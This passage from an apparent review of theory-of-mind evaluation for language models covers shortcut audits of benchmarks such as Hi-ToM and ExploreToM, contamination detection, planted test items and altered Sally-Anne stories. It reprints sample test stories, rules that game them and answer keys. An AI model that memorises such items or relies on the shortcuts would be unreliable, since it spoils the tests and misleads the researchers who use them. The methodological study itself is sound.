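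Shapira and colleagues suggest where such a rule might come from. People rarely write down the obvious, so a model's training text contains few stories in which someone sees exactly where a thing is and then looks for it there. Training chatbots to be helpful may also lead them to treat every detail in a prompt as important, including a label that the character can't read. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't test either one. They also conclude that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task doesn't have the ability in general. That goes too far, because the transparent-container stories, as they acknowledge, require some knowledge of physics.

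### An audit of eight benchmarks

Researchers found most of these shortcuts by reading the items and following hunches. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, developed a procedure for finding them after a puzzling result. They had trained a model on Hi-ToM, a set of stories with questions of increasing depth. The model's written reasoning was incoherent, yet it scored over 95% on third- and fourth-order questions, compared with 89.5% on the easier first- and second-order ones.

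The first part of their audit looks for rules about events:

1. Draw a small sample of questions with their answers, balanced across question types, orders and correct answers.
2. Show the sample to a language model and ask it to propose rules that might give the answers cheaply, such as "pick the last container mentioned".
3. Write each rule as a short program that involves no learning.
4. Run the program on a separate set of questions that the language model hasn't seen.

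Step 4 guards against rules that fit the sample by accident. The accuracy of rule $h_k$ is the share of held-out questions $x$ for which it gives the correct answer $y$:

$$A(h_k) = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{probe}}|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_{\text{probe}}} \mathbf{1}\{h_k(x) = y\}$$

The audit compares this with whichever is higher, guessing at random among $K$ options or always giving the commonest answer, and flags the rule if it does at least 20 percentage points better:

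$$A(h_k) - A_0 \ge 0.2, \qquad A_0 = \max\{1/K,\ A_{\text{majority}}\}$$

The gain must also be statistically significant (p < 0.05). Zhong and colleagues ran the search three times on each benchmark and flagged the benchmark if they found at least one successful rule.

Because the margin is fixed, the audit is much stricter with some tests than with others. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) still uses the Hi-ToM benchmark and notes that its questions have 15 options. Chance accuracy is therefore 6.7%, and a rule that is right only 27% of the time could get the set flagged. With two equally common options, a rule has to be right 70% of the time. If one answer is correct 85% of the time, no rule can get the set flagged, because it would have to be right 105% of the time.

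The second part looks for cues in the wording. For each simple feature $Z$ of an option, such as its length or how many words it shares with the story, the audit measures how much $Z$ reveals about $Y$, whether the option is correct. The measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing $Z$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$:

$$I(Z;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)$$

Here $H(Y)$, the entropy of $Y$, is the total uncertainty about correctness, and $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the feature is known. Dividing by $H(Y)$ puts the result on a scale from 0 (the feature provides no information about correctness) to 1 (the feature fully determines it). The audit averages the results over all the features and flags the benchmark if the average is 0.15 or more.

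Suppose the option sharing more words with the story is correct 80% of the time in a two-option test. That feature scores 0.28, well over the threshold. At 70% it scores only 0.12 and passes, though a model that used it would still do much better than chance. Averaging across features makes the check even more lenient. If one feature out of seven predicted every answer and the other six had no predictive value, the average would be 0.14 and the benchmark would pass.

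Zhong and colleagues flagged four of the eight benchmarks: ExploreToM, ToMi, Hi-ToM and FANToM, which consists of conversations that people join and leave. These are some of the rules that worked:

| Benchmark | Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM | Asked which room, name the only or most prominent room | 98%, on 58% of the questions |
| ExploreToM | Asked which container, name the one mentioned last | 72%, on the other 42% |
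| ToMi | If the question says "really" or "now", name the last container | 100% of such questions |
| ToMi | If it says "beginning", name the first container | 98% of such questions |
| FANToM | Asked whether someone knows a fact, say "yes" if their name is in the short context | 85% of such questions |
| FANToM | Of two factual answers, reject the one containing "does not provide" | 100% of such questions |
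| Hi-ToM | Name the object's location when the outermost person left | 95% overall, 99% on third- and fourth-order questions |

The two ExploreToM rules together answer 87% of items correctly, and adding a rule about the first container mentioned raises this to 91%. Across the flagged benchmarks, the shortcuts score more than 10 points higher than GPT-4o, a strong OpenAI model that had no extra training.

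Some rows show a more serious problem than others. The ToMi rules answer only control questions, which don't require theory of mind. The two rules reach 75% on ToMi as a whole, but a ToMi story normally has six questions, two of them controls. If the audited questions had the same mix, accuracy on the belief questions was only about 63%, against 50% for guessing. The problem is worse in ExploreToM, where room questions make up more than half of the set. If a story mentions only one room, a question about the room can't separate a model that tracks beliefs from one that doesn't.

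Zhong and colleagues conclude that questions a model can answer by tracking how objects and people move are prone to shortcuts, while questions about intentions are more robust. Eight benchmarks are limited evidence for this, especially because two of the four that passed use video.

A benchmark that passes the audit may still contain shortcuts, although the paper calls the other four "shortcut-free". The search can find only rules that a language model proposes, and Zhong and colleagues estimate that it catches about 80% of the simple ones. They also trained a model on the answers in OpenToM, a set of stories that had passed, and it scored 83.1%. When they changed a few words so that the correct answer flipped ("like" to "dislike", for example), it scored 66.0%. A few of the rewrites were ambiguous, but the 17-point drop suggests that the model had partly learned to rely on something other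 than the words that decide the answer.

### The Hi-ToM rule on a short story

He, Wu and colleagues (2023) designed *HI-TOM* partly to remove an older shortcut, in which the answer was always the object's first or last location. Their stories have five characters and an average of seven containers, and in half of the stories characters make false claims about where things are. They also checked how far into the story the correct container appeared, and found the answers spread fairly evenly, with between 19% and 29% in each quarter of the story.

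They had checked positions in the text, however, and the rule in the audit depends on events. In each round of a Hi-ToM story, characters enter a room together and then leave one at a time, and each may move the object before going. The following story is a shorter one of the same shape:

> Nora, Felix and Priya enter the kitchen. The lemon is in the bowl. Nora moves the lemon to the jar and leaves. Felix moves the lemon to the tin and leaves. Priya moves the lemon to the basket and leaves.

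The test question is "Where does Nora think Felix thinks Priya thinks the lemon is?" Nora is the outermost person, the one whose thoughts contain all the others. The lemon was in the jar when she left, so the rule gives "jar". This is correct because Nora saw none of the later moves and has no reason to suppose that Felix or Priya thinks the lemon is anywhere else. But applying the rule doesn't require considering Felix or Priya.

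It does less well when the outermost person leaves later:

| Where does ... think the lemon is? | Rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nora think Felix thinks Priya | Jar | Jar |
| Felix think Priya | Tin | Tin |
| Felix think Nora | Tin | Jar |
| Priya think Felix thinks Nora | Basket | Jar |

Felix watched Nora leave while the lemon was in the jar, so he knows she missed the move to the tin. In the Hi-ToM paper, He and colleagues write that their program picks the people in each question at random, which should make questions like the last two common. So it is hard to see how the rule, as Zhong and colleagues word it, could be right 99% of the time. The rule also fails on a Hi-ToM item that Lu and colleagues reprint. Oliver, the outermost person, last leaves the room while the tangerine is in the red drawer, but the official answer is the blue pantry.

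A slightly different rule does fit, which is to find whoever left *first* among all the people in the question and name the object's location at that moment. This gives the correct answer in all four rows above, and "blue pantry" for the tangerine. The program behind the 95% and 99% may have used a rule closer to this one, but that is a guess.

For a question about one person, neither rule is much of a shortcut, because anyone would work out what Nora believes by working out where the lemon was when she left. For second-order questions, the first-to-leave rule is a shortcut, because it replaces reasoning about what one person thinks another believes with a single lookup. In a simple story like this one, the lookup and the full reasoning always give the same answer, so no number of correct answers can show which one a model used.

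### What models learn from flagged data

Since a shortcut earns the same marks as real reasoning, a model trained on flagged data might learn only the shortcut. Zhong and colleagues trained models from the Qwen 2.5 family on ExploreToM in three ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the correct answers. In reinforcement learning with reasoning, it writes out a chain of thought and earns a reward if the final answer is right, whatever the reasoning was like. The third method is reinforcement learning without the written reasoning. They then tested the models on Hi-ToM. (3B and 7B are the models' sizes, in billions of parameters.)

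| Model | Training on ExploreToM | Score on ExploreToM | Score on Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None | 49.5% | 38.5% |
| 3B | Answers only | 96.4% | 32.5% |
| 3B | Reinforcement, with reasoning | 93.2% | 31.3% |
| 3B | Reinforcement, without reasoning | 95.8% | 32.0% |
| 7B | None | 62.0% | 43.6% |
| 7B | Answers only | 95.8% | 34.2% |
| 7B | Reinforcement, with reasoning | 94.3% | 35.3% |
| 7B | Reinforcement, without reasoning | 96.1% | 34.0% |

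The 3B model did as well on ExploreToM as one more than twice its size, as one would expect if the models only had to learn a simple rule. The written reasoning also became less logically consistent, with its score from other language models acting as judges falling from 4.5 out of 10 before training to 1.0 afterwards. Its score for faithfulness to the story rose from 3.2 to 9.8, but Zhong and colleagues dismiss this gain because a chain of thought that goes almost straight to the answer leaves little room for invention.

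The transfer test has an obvious weakness because Hi-ToM failed the same audit. If scores on Hi-ToM had risen, it would have been impossible to tell whether the models had become better at tracking beliefs or had found the rule about exits. But the scores fell, and a low score is easier to interpret. A model that had learned to track beliefs in general should have done well on Hi-ToM, with or without a shortcut, so these models probably hadn't. It is less clear that training on ExploreToM damaged anything. The original 38.5% may have come partly from habits that happened to produce correct answers, such as favouring the first container mentioned, and the training may have replaced them with other habits.

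Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, ran a cleaner version of the test by including OpenToM, a benchmark the later audit didn't flag. They too trained the 7B model on ExploreToM by reinforcement learning with written reasoning. Its ExploreToM score rose from 57.5% to 85.1%. Its scores on the flagged benchmarks fell, from 44.4% to 37.1% on Hi-ToM and from 27.0% to 14.5% on FANToM. Its OpenToM score barely changed, from 59.2% to 60.0%. These results support the claim that what the model learned doesn't carry over to other benchmarks, but not the stronger claim that training on shortcuts harms theory of mind.

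Gains from training did not carry over from one question format to another, even within one benchmark. After training on FANToM, the model answered 91.5% of the two-choice belief questions correctly. When it had to list everyone who knew a fact, or everyone who could answer a question, it scored 40.9%, slightly below its 43.0% before training. If it had learned to track who knew what, its scores should have improved on both formats.

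Sarangi and Salam found that a model trained on the first three orders of Hi-ToM questions did better on fourth-order questions, which it had never seen, than on first-order ones. Before training, it scored 65.8% on first-order questions and 34.2% on fourth-order ones. After training, it scored 73.3% and 94.2%. They attribute this to an unspecified feature of the templates that becomes more useful at higher orders.

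One possible shortcut is to always name the object's location when the first character left, without checking which characters the question involves. In a one-round story without false claims, this gives the correct answer whenever the question involves that character. A fourth-order question involves four of the five characters, so if the program picks them at random, there is an 80% chance that the first to leave is among them. For third-, second- and first-order questions, the chance is 60%, 40% and 20%, so a model using this shortcut would do better as the questions got deeper. It would also get some other questions right when the object stayed put. When Sarangi and Salam trained a model on fourth-order questions alone, it scored 35.0%, 52.5%, 73.3% and 85.8% on first- to fourth-order questions. These scores are close to what the shortcut would produce, although Sarangi and Salam didn't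 test for it and other habits might produce a similar climb.

### Does a model need to write out its reasoning?

Lu and colleagues reached a related conclusion by comparing two ways of training Qwen models. They used 2,000 questions in the style of Hi-ToM and 1,200 from ExploreToM, leaving out ExploreToM's lopsided yes-or-no questions. If the benchmarks required step-by-step reasoning about minds, reinforcement learning with written reasoning should have beaten training on answers alone, but it mostly didn't. On Hi-ToM, the 7B model scored 87.3% after training on answers alone and 83.3% after reinforcement learning, while the 3B model scored 87.0% and 81.2%.

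The smaller models also stopped reasoning visibly. Reinforcement learning shortened the 1.5B model's responses by 88% while raising its Hi-ToM score from 40.7% to 79.2%. A 7B model built for long inputs still wrote long reasoning, which seemed useful. When Lu and colleagues gave that reasoning to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o-mini's score on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 91.8%. The score still reached 77.3% when they removed the concluding sentence from the reasoning.

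These results show that a model can do well on the benchmarks without writing out any reasoning about minds. But a model trained only on answers might still use its internal activations to work out what each character believes, so the results don't rule out unwritten reasoning. People also answer the Sally question without first reasoning aloud.

Zhong and colleagues reply that Lu and colleagues used flagged benchmarks, which a simple rule can solve without written reasoning. Reasoning did help on the benchmarks that passed their audit. On ToMATO, a set of conversations, a 7B model scored 90.0% after reinforcement learning with reasoning and 87.9% after training on answers. The gap was wider on OpenToM (89.1% against 83.1%), where reasoning gave an advantage of about 10 points on second-order questions and none on first-order ones. This pattern would be expected if writing out reasoning helps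 a model track what one person thinks another believes.

The gains from training on OpenToM with reasoning aren't strong evidence of a general ability. The model's score rose by more than 40 points on OpenToM itself but by only 2.9 points on ToMATO, from 67.5% to 70.4%, so most of what it learned was specific to OpenToM. It also gained 9 points on ExploreToM, but that gain is hard to interpret because ExploreToM is a flagged benchmark. Training on answers alone did worse and lowered the ToMATO score to 56.8%.

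### A shortcut that exists and a shortcut that a model uses

Because the audit examines only benchmarks, it can show that a rule would score 95% on Hi-ToM but not that any particular model follows the rule. Some models score too low to be following it. Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4o, with no extra training, scored 69.0% on Hi-ToM and 46.2% on a larger set of fourth-order questions from the same program. A model applying a rule that works 99% of the time on such questions would have scored about twice as high on the larger set. Zhong and colleagues themselves consider the flagged benchmarks acceptable for evaluation and object mainly to training on them. That is reasonable for a model that has never been trained on such stories, but developers seldom publish enough about their training data for anyone to check.

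The evidence that the trained models use shortcuts is stronger because it comes from the pattern of their scores. They did better on harder questions, and what they learned on one benchmark didn't help on another. But this evidence doesn't show which shortcut they used, and a model may use a shortcut for some questions and track beliefs for others.

To find out whether a model uses a particular shortcut, an experimenter needs items on which the shortcut and the correct reasoning give different answers. "Where does Priya think Felix thinks Nora thinks the lemon is?" is enough to test the rule about the outermost person, since a model that follows it will answer "basket" instead of "jar". The first-to-leave rule gives the correct answer to that question, so testing it requires changing the story. If Nora stops outside the kitchen window and watches Felix move the lemon to the tin, she will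 think it is in the tin, but a model that only looks up where the lemon was when she left will still answer "jar".

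## Memorised test items and familiar test formats

Besides exploiting regularities in the test items, as it does when it takes a shortcut, a model can answer correctly because its training data contained the items or something close to them. Researchers call this contamination. The Sally-Anne story is an extreme case, since psychologists, teachers and journalists have been retelling it for about forty years.

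### Four kinds of exposure

The training data may contain the exact item, with "basket" as its answer. It may contain a near copy, in which Sally drops her marble into a basket and goes for a walk. It may contain thousands of stories with the same template, in which someone puts an object away and leaves, someone else moves it, and the first person comes back. Or it may contain descriptions of the test and its scoring, such as a textbook passage explaining that "basket" is correct and that most three-year-olds say "box".

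Each kind of exposure could help with different items:

| Training data contained | Original item | Same story, reworded | Omar's phone, moved from a drawer to a coat | Sally stays and watches the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact item | Yes | Perhaps | No | No |
| A near copy | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The template | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Knowledge of the test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it covers true-belief controls |

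If Sally stays in the room, the correct answer is "box", but a model relying on the item, the near copy or the template would tend to answer "basket". Knowledge of the test is harder to classify because a textbook also explains *why* Sally will look in the basket in the original story. A model that correctly applied that explanation to unfamiliar stories would have learned something about beliefs by reading.

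In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) distinguish contamination with test items from contamination with the task. They illustrate task contamination with school maths problems. A model trained on three such problems may have to reason through a fourth, but one trained on 10,000 may solve the next by completing a familiar pattern.

### Asking a model to recite the test

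The simplest way to detect memorised items is to ask the model for them. A researcher can name a benchmark and request an example with its answer, or give an item's first sentence and request the next.

Chan, Chung and colleagues (2026) used both checks in *MuSeToM*, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell when new evidence should change a character's mind. They adapted its stories from OpenToM and BigToM, a set of stories written by a language model. They ran each check 100 times per source benchmark on two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2-Thinking. None of the 800 replies matched a source story, even loosely. *XToM* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, also reports no matches for FANToM or NegotiationToM, a set of negotiation dialogues. It lists ToMi as possibly contaminated because ToMi is older than the models.

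These results make wholesale memorisation unlikely. But zero matches in 100 independent trials is compatible with a true rate as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. Chan and colleagues also evaluated 16 other models without checking them for contamination, and they say they can't completely rule out contamination.

A model may also have memorised more than it reproduces. In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models on text containing passages they had inserted a known number of times. One model with 8 billion parameters assigned measurably higher probability to Wikipedia passages inserted four times, but it didn't reproduce them more often until they had been inserted 16 times. Reproduction also depended on the prompt. The models could complete a fictional person's ID code when given the rest of the biography, but not when given only the name. Similarly,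 a model might fail to reproduce a memorised test item when given only the name of the benchmark.

A model's continuation of a test item can also match the original text even if the model was not trained on that particular benchmark, so a match can mislead. For example, after "Sally puts her marble in the basket", a model could guess that she leaves the room.

### Knowing a test without knowing its items

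Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, separated models' memory of test items from their knowledge of what the items measure. They tested 21 models on four psychological questionnaires, which cover personality, values, moral concerns and "dark" traits such as narcissism. The questionnaires don't test theory of mind, and their questions have no right answers.

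| What the model had to do | Average result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce an item, given its number | Similarity of 0.31 | 0.32 for a generic description of the trait |
| Fill in an item's missing keyword | 39% correct | No reliable baseline |
| Say which trait an item measures | 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.2 for guessing among five traits |
| State the score for each possible reply | Wrong by 0.44 points | 1.60 for guessing on a five-point scale |
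| Reply so as to obtain a given score | Wrong by 0.45 points | 1.73 for guessing on a five-point scale |

On average, the models' reproductions matched the test items no better than a generic description would, but GPT-5's were much closer, with a similarity of 0.56 and 79% of the keywords. Nearly all the models could identify what the items measured. Han and colleagues also count this as memorisation, which is doubtful because the wording of an item can reveal what it measures. For example, one personality item asks people whether they are "reserved", and anyone who knows the word can tell that it concerns extraversion.

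A model that can't recite a questionnaire may still be able to get a particular score on it when asked. With the Sally-Anne test, the equivalent would be answering "basket" when asked to pass and "box" when asked to reply like a typical three-year-old.

### Searching the training data

If developers publish their training data, researchers can search it for the test items, usually by looking for shared runs of words. Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, compared stories from their own generator with C4, a large collection of web text, and found no shared run of five words. That makes exact copies unlikely, at least in C4. But the story about Omar's phone might also share no such run with the Sally story, even though both follow the same template.

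Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched by meaning instead. They looked for "semantic duplicates", training texts that differ in wording from a test item but would teach a model to solve it. They examined all the later-stage training data of Olmo 3, an open-data model, and a 1% sample of its earlier data. They retrieved the texts closest in meaning to each test item, then used a language model to classify which were duplicates.

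They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. The best standard filter would have removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones. "Contamination" is a harsh word for some of these duplicates, because MBPP includes everyday tasks that programmers often write about, such as flattening a nested list. Retellings of Sally-Anne are likewise an ordinary part of writing about psychology, and a filter that looks for copied wording will miss most of them.

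When a model's training data is secret, researchers can check the probabilities it gives to text for signs that it was trained on the test items. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* describes one method, which reorders the text and measures how its probability changes. A model trained on a published file of items should give the original order a higher probability than a shuffled one.

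Methods based on probabilities often miss test items that appear rarely in the training data. Wei and colleagues tried four of these methods on a 1-billion-parameter model after planting questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, in its training data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best method scored 0.52 at telling questions planted once from questions never planted. All four scored almost 1 for questions planted 256 times.

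### Measuring the drop after rewording

If a model depends on familiar wording, its score should fall when the wording changes. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested six models on 100 MMLU questions, which cover academic and professional knowledge, not theory of mind. GPT-4o wrote a paraphrase of each question and an indirect version that described key subjects instead of naming them. An indirect version of a Sally story might call Sally "the girl who owns the marble".

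Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the original questions to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. Reddy M and Karmakar take this as a sign of memorisation, but accuracy could also have fallen because a rewrite can introduce ambiguity and because an indirect description requires the model to work out what is being described. GPT-4o, which wrote the new versions, did slightly better on the indirect questions than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on the originals, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so something may have gone wrong with the prompts or the marking. The paper's breakdown by subject gives an average drop of 11.5 points, rather than 7.0, for what should be the same comparison between original and indirect questions.

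Reddy M and Karmakar also blanked out a word in each question, or one of the wrong options, and asked the models to restore it. They flagged 72.5% of the questions as memorised on average. This figure is probably far too high, because models can often infer the missing word from context. For example, a model could complete "Sally comes back and wants her ___" without having memorised the Sally story.

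Paraphrasing also fails to detect models that have learned a test's template, because a reworded Sally-Anne story still fits the template and these models will still answer correctly.

### Test items planted on purpose

All of these methods are used to infer what was in a finished model's training data. Wei and colleagues controlled the data instead. They trained pairs of models on the same text, but planted extra material in the data for one model in each pair, including test items from several benchmarks. They randomly chose which items to plant, between 1 and 256 times each, and which to leave out. A consistent difference in accuracy between the planted and unplanted items can therefore be attributed to the planting.

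In models trained on 100 billion tokens, planting a single copy of a test item in the training data was enough to raise accuracy on some benchmarks, but the gain rarely extended to other items. The clearest case is WinoGrande, whose items come in minimal pairs, which are almost identical sentences with opposite answers. One sentence in a pair might be "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the ___ is too large", and the other would replace "large" with "small". Wei and colleagues planted only one sentence from each pair. The models did worse on its twin than on sentences unrelated to anything planted, as they would if they had memorised "trophy" and gave that answer to both.

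The Sally story and the version in which she stays in the room form a similar pair. A model that had memorised only the usual story would tend to answer "basket" to both.

The gain also did not carry over to a new question format. When Wei and colleagues planted WinoGrande items as multiple-choice questions and tested them as sentences with a blank, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. Planting paraphrases of MMLU questions didn't improve accuracy on the original questions either. That result is less informative, because the corresponding 8-billion-parameter model without planted items scored only 28% on MMLU, barely above chance. It had little relevant knowledge for the paraphrases to build on.

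In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found equally narrow gains with much smaller models. They added up to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, to the training data. Scores approached the maximum at around 100 copies and fell to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers. But the same models trained without the copies couldn't solve such problems at all, so the contaminated models had no mathematical ability to use on the altered versions.

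Memory can be more flexible than this. Wei and colleagues also planted fictional biographies. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on many paraphrases of each biography supplied personal details more accurately, when given only the person's name, than one trained on exact copies. The Sally-Anne story has appeared in many wordings, so a model's memory of it may be similarly flexible.

### Learning a template without memorising its items

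Spiesberger and colleagues got a very different result when they trained Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to 87.9% on the problems it had trained on, and to 87.3% on the half it had never seen. Training on near copies of the problems worked just as well as training on exact copies. The model's score on a related set of detective puzzles stayed at about 28%. This suggests the model learned something specific to MuSR, but the score is so close to the 24% expected from guessing that the puzzles are a poor test of whether anything carried over.

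The contrast with WinoGrande has several possible causes. Wei and colleagues scattered questions and answers through a huge body of text, while Spiesberger and colleagues trained a finished model directly on solutions with the reasoning written out. Another possible cause is the benchmark itself. Training on exact copies of half of MBPP raised the score by 16.6 points on that half but by only 2.4 points on the other, perhaps because each programming exercise needs its own idea. Theory-of-mind benchmarks generated from templates, such as ToMi and Hi-ToM, are probably more like MuSR than MBPP.

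A model that fails to recite test items may therefore still have learned their template. Olmo 3 gained 21 points on MuSR problems that this training had never included, so asking it to recite them would have found no memorised text.

Getachew and Saparov offer some evidence that models have learned the Sally-Anne template. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 both scored 100% on five-event stories with the Sally-Anne layout. On randomly generated stories of the same length, which also required working out what a character believed, they scored 75% and 87%. Familiarity with the template may explain the gap, but the random stories may also be harder, since people move between connected rooms and events have no fixed order.

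### Training away

Contamination can also happen after a test has exposed a weakness. Suppose a researcher publishes a story in which Sally watches Anne through a glass door, and a chatbot wrongly answers "basket". The developer adds the story to the next round of training, and the chatbot then answers "box". It may have learned that people can see through glass, or only that this story goes with "box". In the second case the chatbot's method hasn't changed, and it may fail again if Sally watches on a security camera. Hu and colleagues warn about this kind of "training away".

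They distinguish training away from ordinary contamination, which can make a new model look better than an old one. Training away makes the same product appear to improve, because a company can update a chatbot without changing its name. New test items aren't a lasting solution, since a company may collect them as soon as researchers submit them and use them as training material that hides the weakness they were written to expose.

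Hu and colleagues describe a risk but don't show that any company has done this. Training on failures might also change a model's method. Nwadike and colleagues point to experiments in which networks first memorised their training examples and only much later began to solve new ones, so enough corrected examples might teach a general rule. A researcher could check this by writing several new stories about cameras, mirrors and windows and testing the model on them before publishing any.

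### Remedies

Newly written stories, such as Kosinski's, prevent a model from recalling exact items unless the writer unconsciously reproduces a published story. But a false-belief story with the classic plot still fits the familiar template, even if its names and objects are new. Kosinski's true-belief controls therefore guarded against template learning better than the new wording did.

Researchers can use a program to generate fresh stories for every test. Getachew and Saparov's program takes a few required events and fills in the rest at random, which also lets researchers vary one feature at a time. But every story follows the program's rules. Once the program is public, a developer can generate training data with it, and a model may learn patterns that hold in all its stories. Sarangi and Salam trained models on Hi-ToM, and the models improved on question types they had never seen,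 apparently because of a feature of Hi-ToM's templates.

Keeping a test set private stops its items from spreading across the web. It offers less protection when the model runs on a company's servers, because the researcher must send the company every question. Outsiders also can't check a private set for shortcuts or wrong answers. Even if kept private, ordinary Sally-Anne stories would be easy for a model that has learned the template.

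Hu and colleagues recommend openly available models that stay fixed. Anyone can download such a model and repeat the test, and the model can't have been trained on items written after its release, though the developer's next model may well be. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites work of this kind by Trott and colleagues, who tested 41 models with open weights. Some developers release a model's weights but not its training data, so Spiesberger and colleagues could search the training text of Olmo 3 but not that of the Qwen models.

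Testing a frozen model on new items guards well against memorised items and against later training that removes a failure, but not against familiar templates. To address templates, Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting a second benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. If training raises the score on only one of the two benchmarks, the model has probably learned something specific to that benchmark.

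### When a model has seen the test

Finding an item in the training data doesn't show that a model answered it from memory, because the model may have forgotten the item or been able to answer it anyway. When Wei and colleagues planted material only during the first quarter of training, the finished model showed no memory of it. They also planted items from MUNCH, a test of understanding metaphors, but models that had never seen the items already got more than 96% right. Seeing the items could have added less than four percentage points, so memory can't explain most of the correct answers.

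What matters is the difference that exposure makes:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{exposed}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{not exposed})$$

Nobody can measure this difference directly for the Sally-Anne test in a commercial model, because there is no otherwise identical model whose training data omitted every version of the story. Reasoning models sometimes name the classic "false belief" test before answering, but a psychologist would also recognise the test and could still work out where Sally will look. A more practical check is to change the story so that the remembered answer is wrong. If Sally stays in the room and the model answers "box", it didn't simply repeat the familiar answer.

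## Altered items whose correct answer changes

An altered item is a familiar test item with a slight change that makes a different answer correct. For example, if Sally watches through a window as Anne moves the marble from the basket to the box, she will look for it in the box. A model that still answers "basket" seems to be responding to how such stories usually go rather than to what Sally saw. But a model that can track beliefs could still fail if the change is easy to miss or misread, for instance if it doesn't realise that the window lets Sally see the move.

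Passing the altered item means little unless the model also passes the original, because a model that always names the marble's real location would pass the altered item too. A model shows that its answer depends on the change only if it gets both items right.

### Ullman's eight alterations

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered two of Kosinski's stories in four ways each. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". In the other, Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box while John is at school. Ullman had GPT-3.5, the best performer in Kosinski's original study, complete two sentences for each version. The first was about what the character believes. In the popcorn story, Sam is delighted to have found the bag, and the second sentence was about what Sam loves eating. In the cat story, it was about where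 John will look for the cat.

The table gives the probability of the familiar answer, which is "chocolate" for the bag and the first container for the cat.

| Change to the story | Sentence about belief | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| *Bag: no change* | 99% | 82% |
| The bag is see-through | 95% | 36% |
| Sam can't read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend Sam believes has told her it holds popcorn | 97% | 81% |
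| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| *Cat: no change* | 98% | 98% |
| Both containers are see-through | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is *on* the basket, then *on* the box | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

GPT-3.5 gave almost the same answer about Sam's belief whatever the story said, but the words about clear plastic did affect its answer on the second sentence, about what Sam loves eating. With the see-through bag, the probability it assigned to chocolate fell from 82% to 36%, and it favoured popcorn.

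Ullman first reported that the model completed both sentences incorrectly for the see-through bag. He later traced the second error to an extra space in his prompt, which switched the model's preferred completion from popcorn to chocolate. If a stray space can reverse a result, the result is weak evidence about how the model understands Sam, whether the model passes or fails. Ullman also tested only one story for each alteration.

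In the story where Sam can't read, she also can't see into the bag, so she has no reason to expect either chocolate or popcorn, and neither word is a correct answer. The model's strong preference for "chocolate" still suggests that it ignored her inability to read. The phone call and the question about Mark are better tests because their correct answers are clearer. John believes what Mark told him, and Mark put the cat in the box himself.

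Ullman argues that a few failures like these should outweigh many successes, as they would for a machine that got the times tables right but failed completely on 213 × 261. His argument holds when the failure has no other likely cause. But a person who knows how to multiply may also get 213 × 261 wrong in their head because they forgot a digit they were carrying. To interpret the mistake, one has to know what the problem required besides knowing how to multiply.

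### Searching for stories that a model fails

Ullman chose not to publish a program for generating alterations, since developers could train models on its output. Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) did publish a program for generating test items, ExploreToM, in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*. It writes new stories and searches for the ones that a particular model gets wrong, so researchers can run it again on each new model.

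ExploreToM first uses a language model to suggest a setting, with names, rooms, an object and some containers. It then builds a plot from a fixed set of actions, such as entering a room, moving an object, salting an apple or telling someone a fact in private. Each action has rules for updating the state of the world and what every character believes. If Beth salts the apple while Anne is out, the program records that the apple is salted, that Beth knows this and that Anne doesn't. ExploreToM takes the questions and their answers from these records.

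Two of the program's options resemble Ullman's alterations. A character can secretly watch an event, perhaps through a security camera, or can be in the room but miss the event because they are distracted by a phone. Both options change who knows what without changing where anything is.

To find difficult plots, ExploreToM uses A\*, a standard search algorithm that extends the most promising candidate first. It adds three actions at a time, tests the target model on the unfinished plot $s$, and calculates

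$$f(s) = g(s) + h(s)$$

The first term, $g(s)$, is the share of questions about the plot that the model answers correctly. The second term, $h(s)$, is a penalty of at most 0.1 for plots that are unlikely to meet the user's requirements, such as having exactly three characters. The search favors plots with lower totals. Suppose the model gets 60% of the questions right on one plot and 30% on another, with penalties of 0.02 and 0.08. The totals are 0.62 and 0.38, so the search extends the second plot, where the model already does worse.

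Sclar and colleagues report accuracies as low as 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B on questions about what one character believes or knows. These are the lowest of 18 results for each model, one for each combination of permitted actions. The highest were 77% and 75%.

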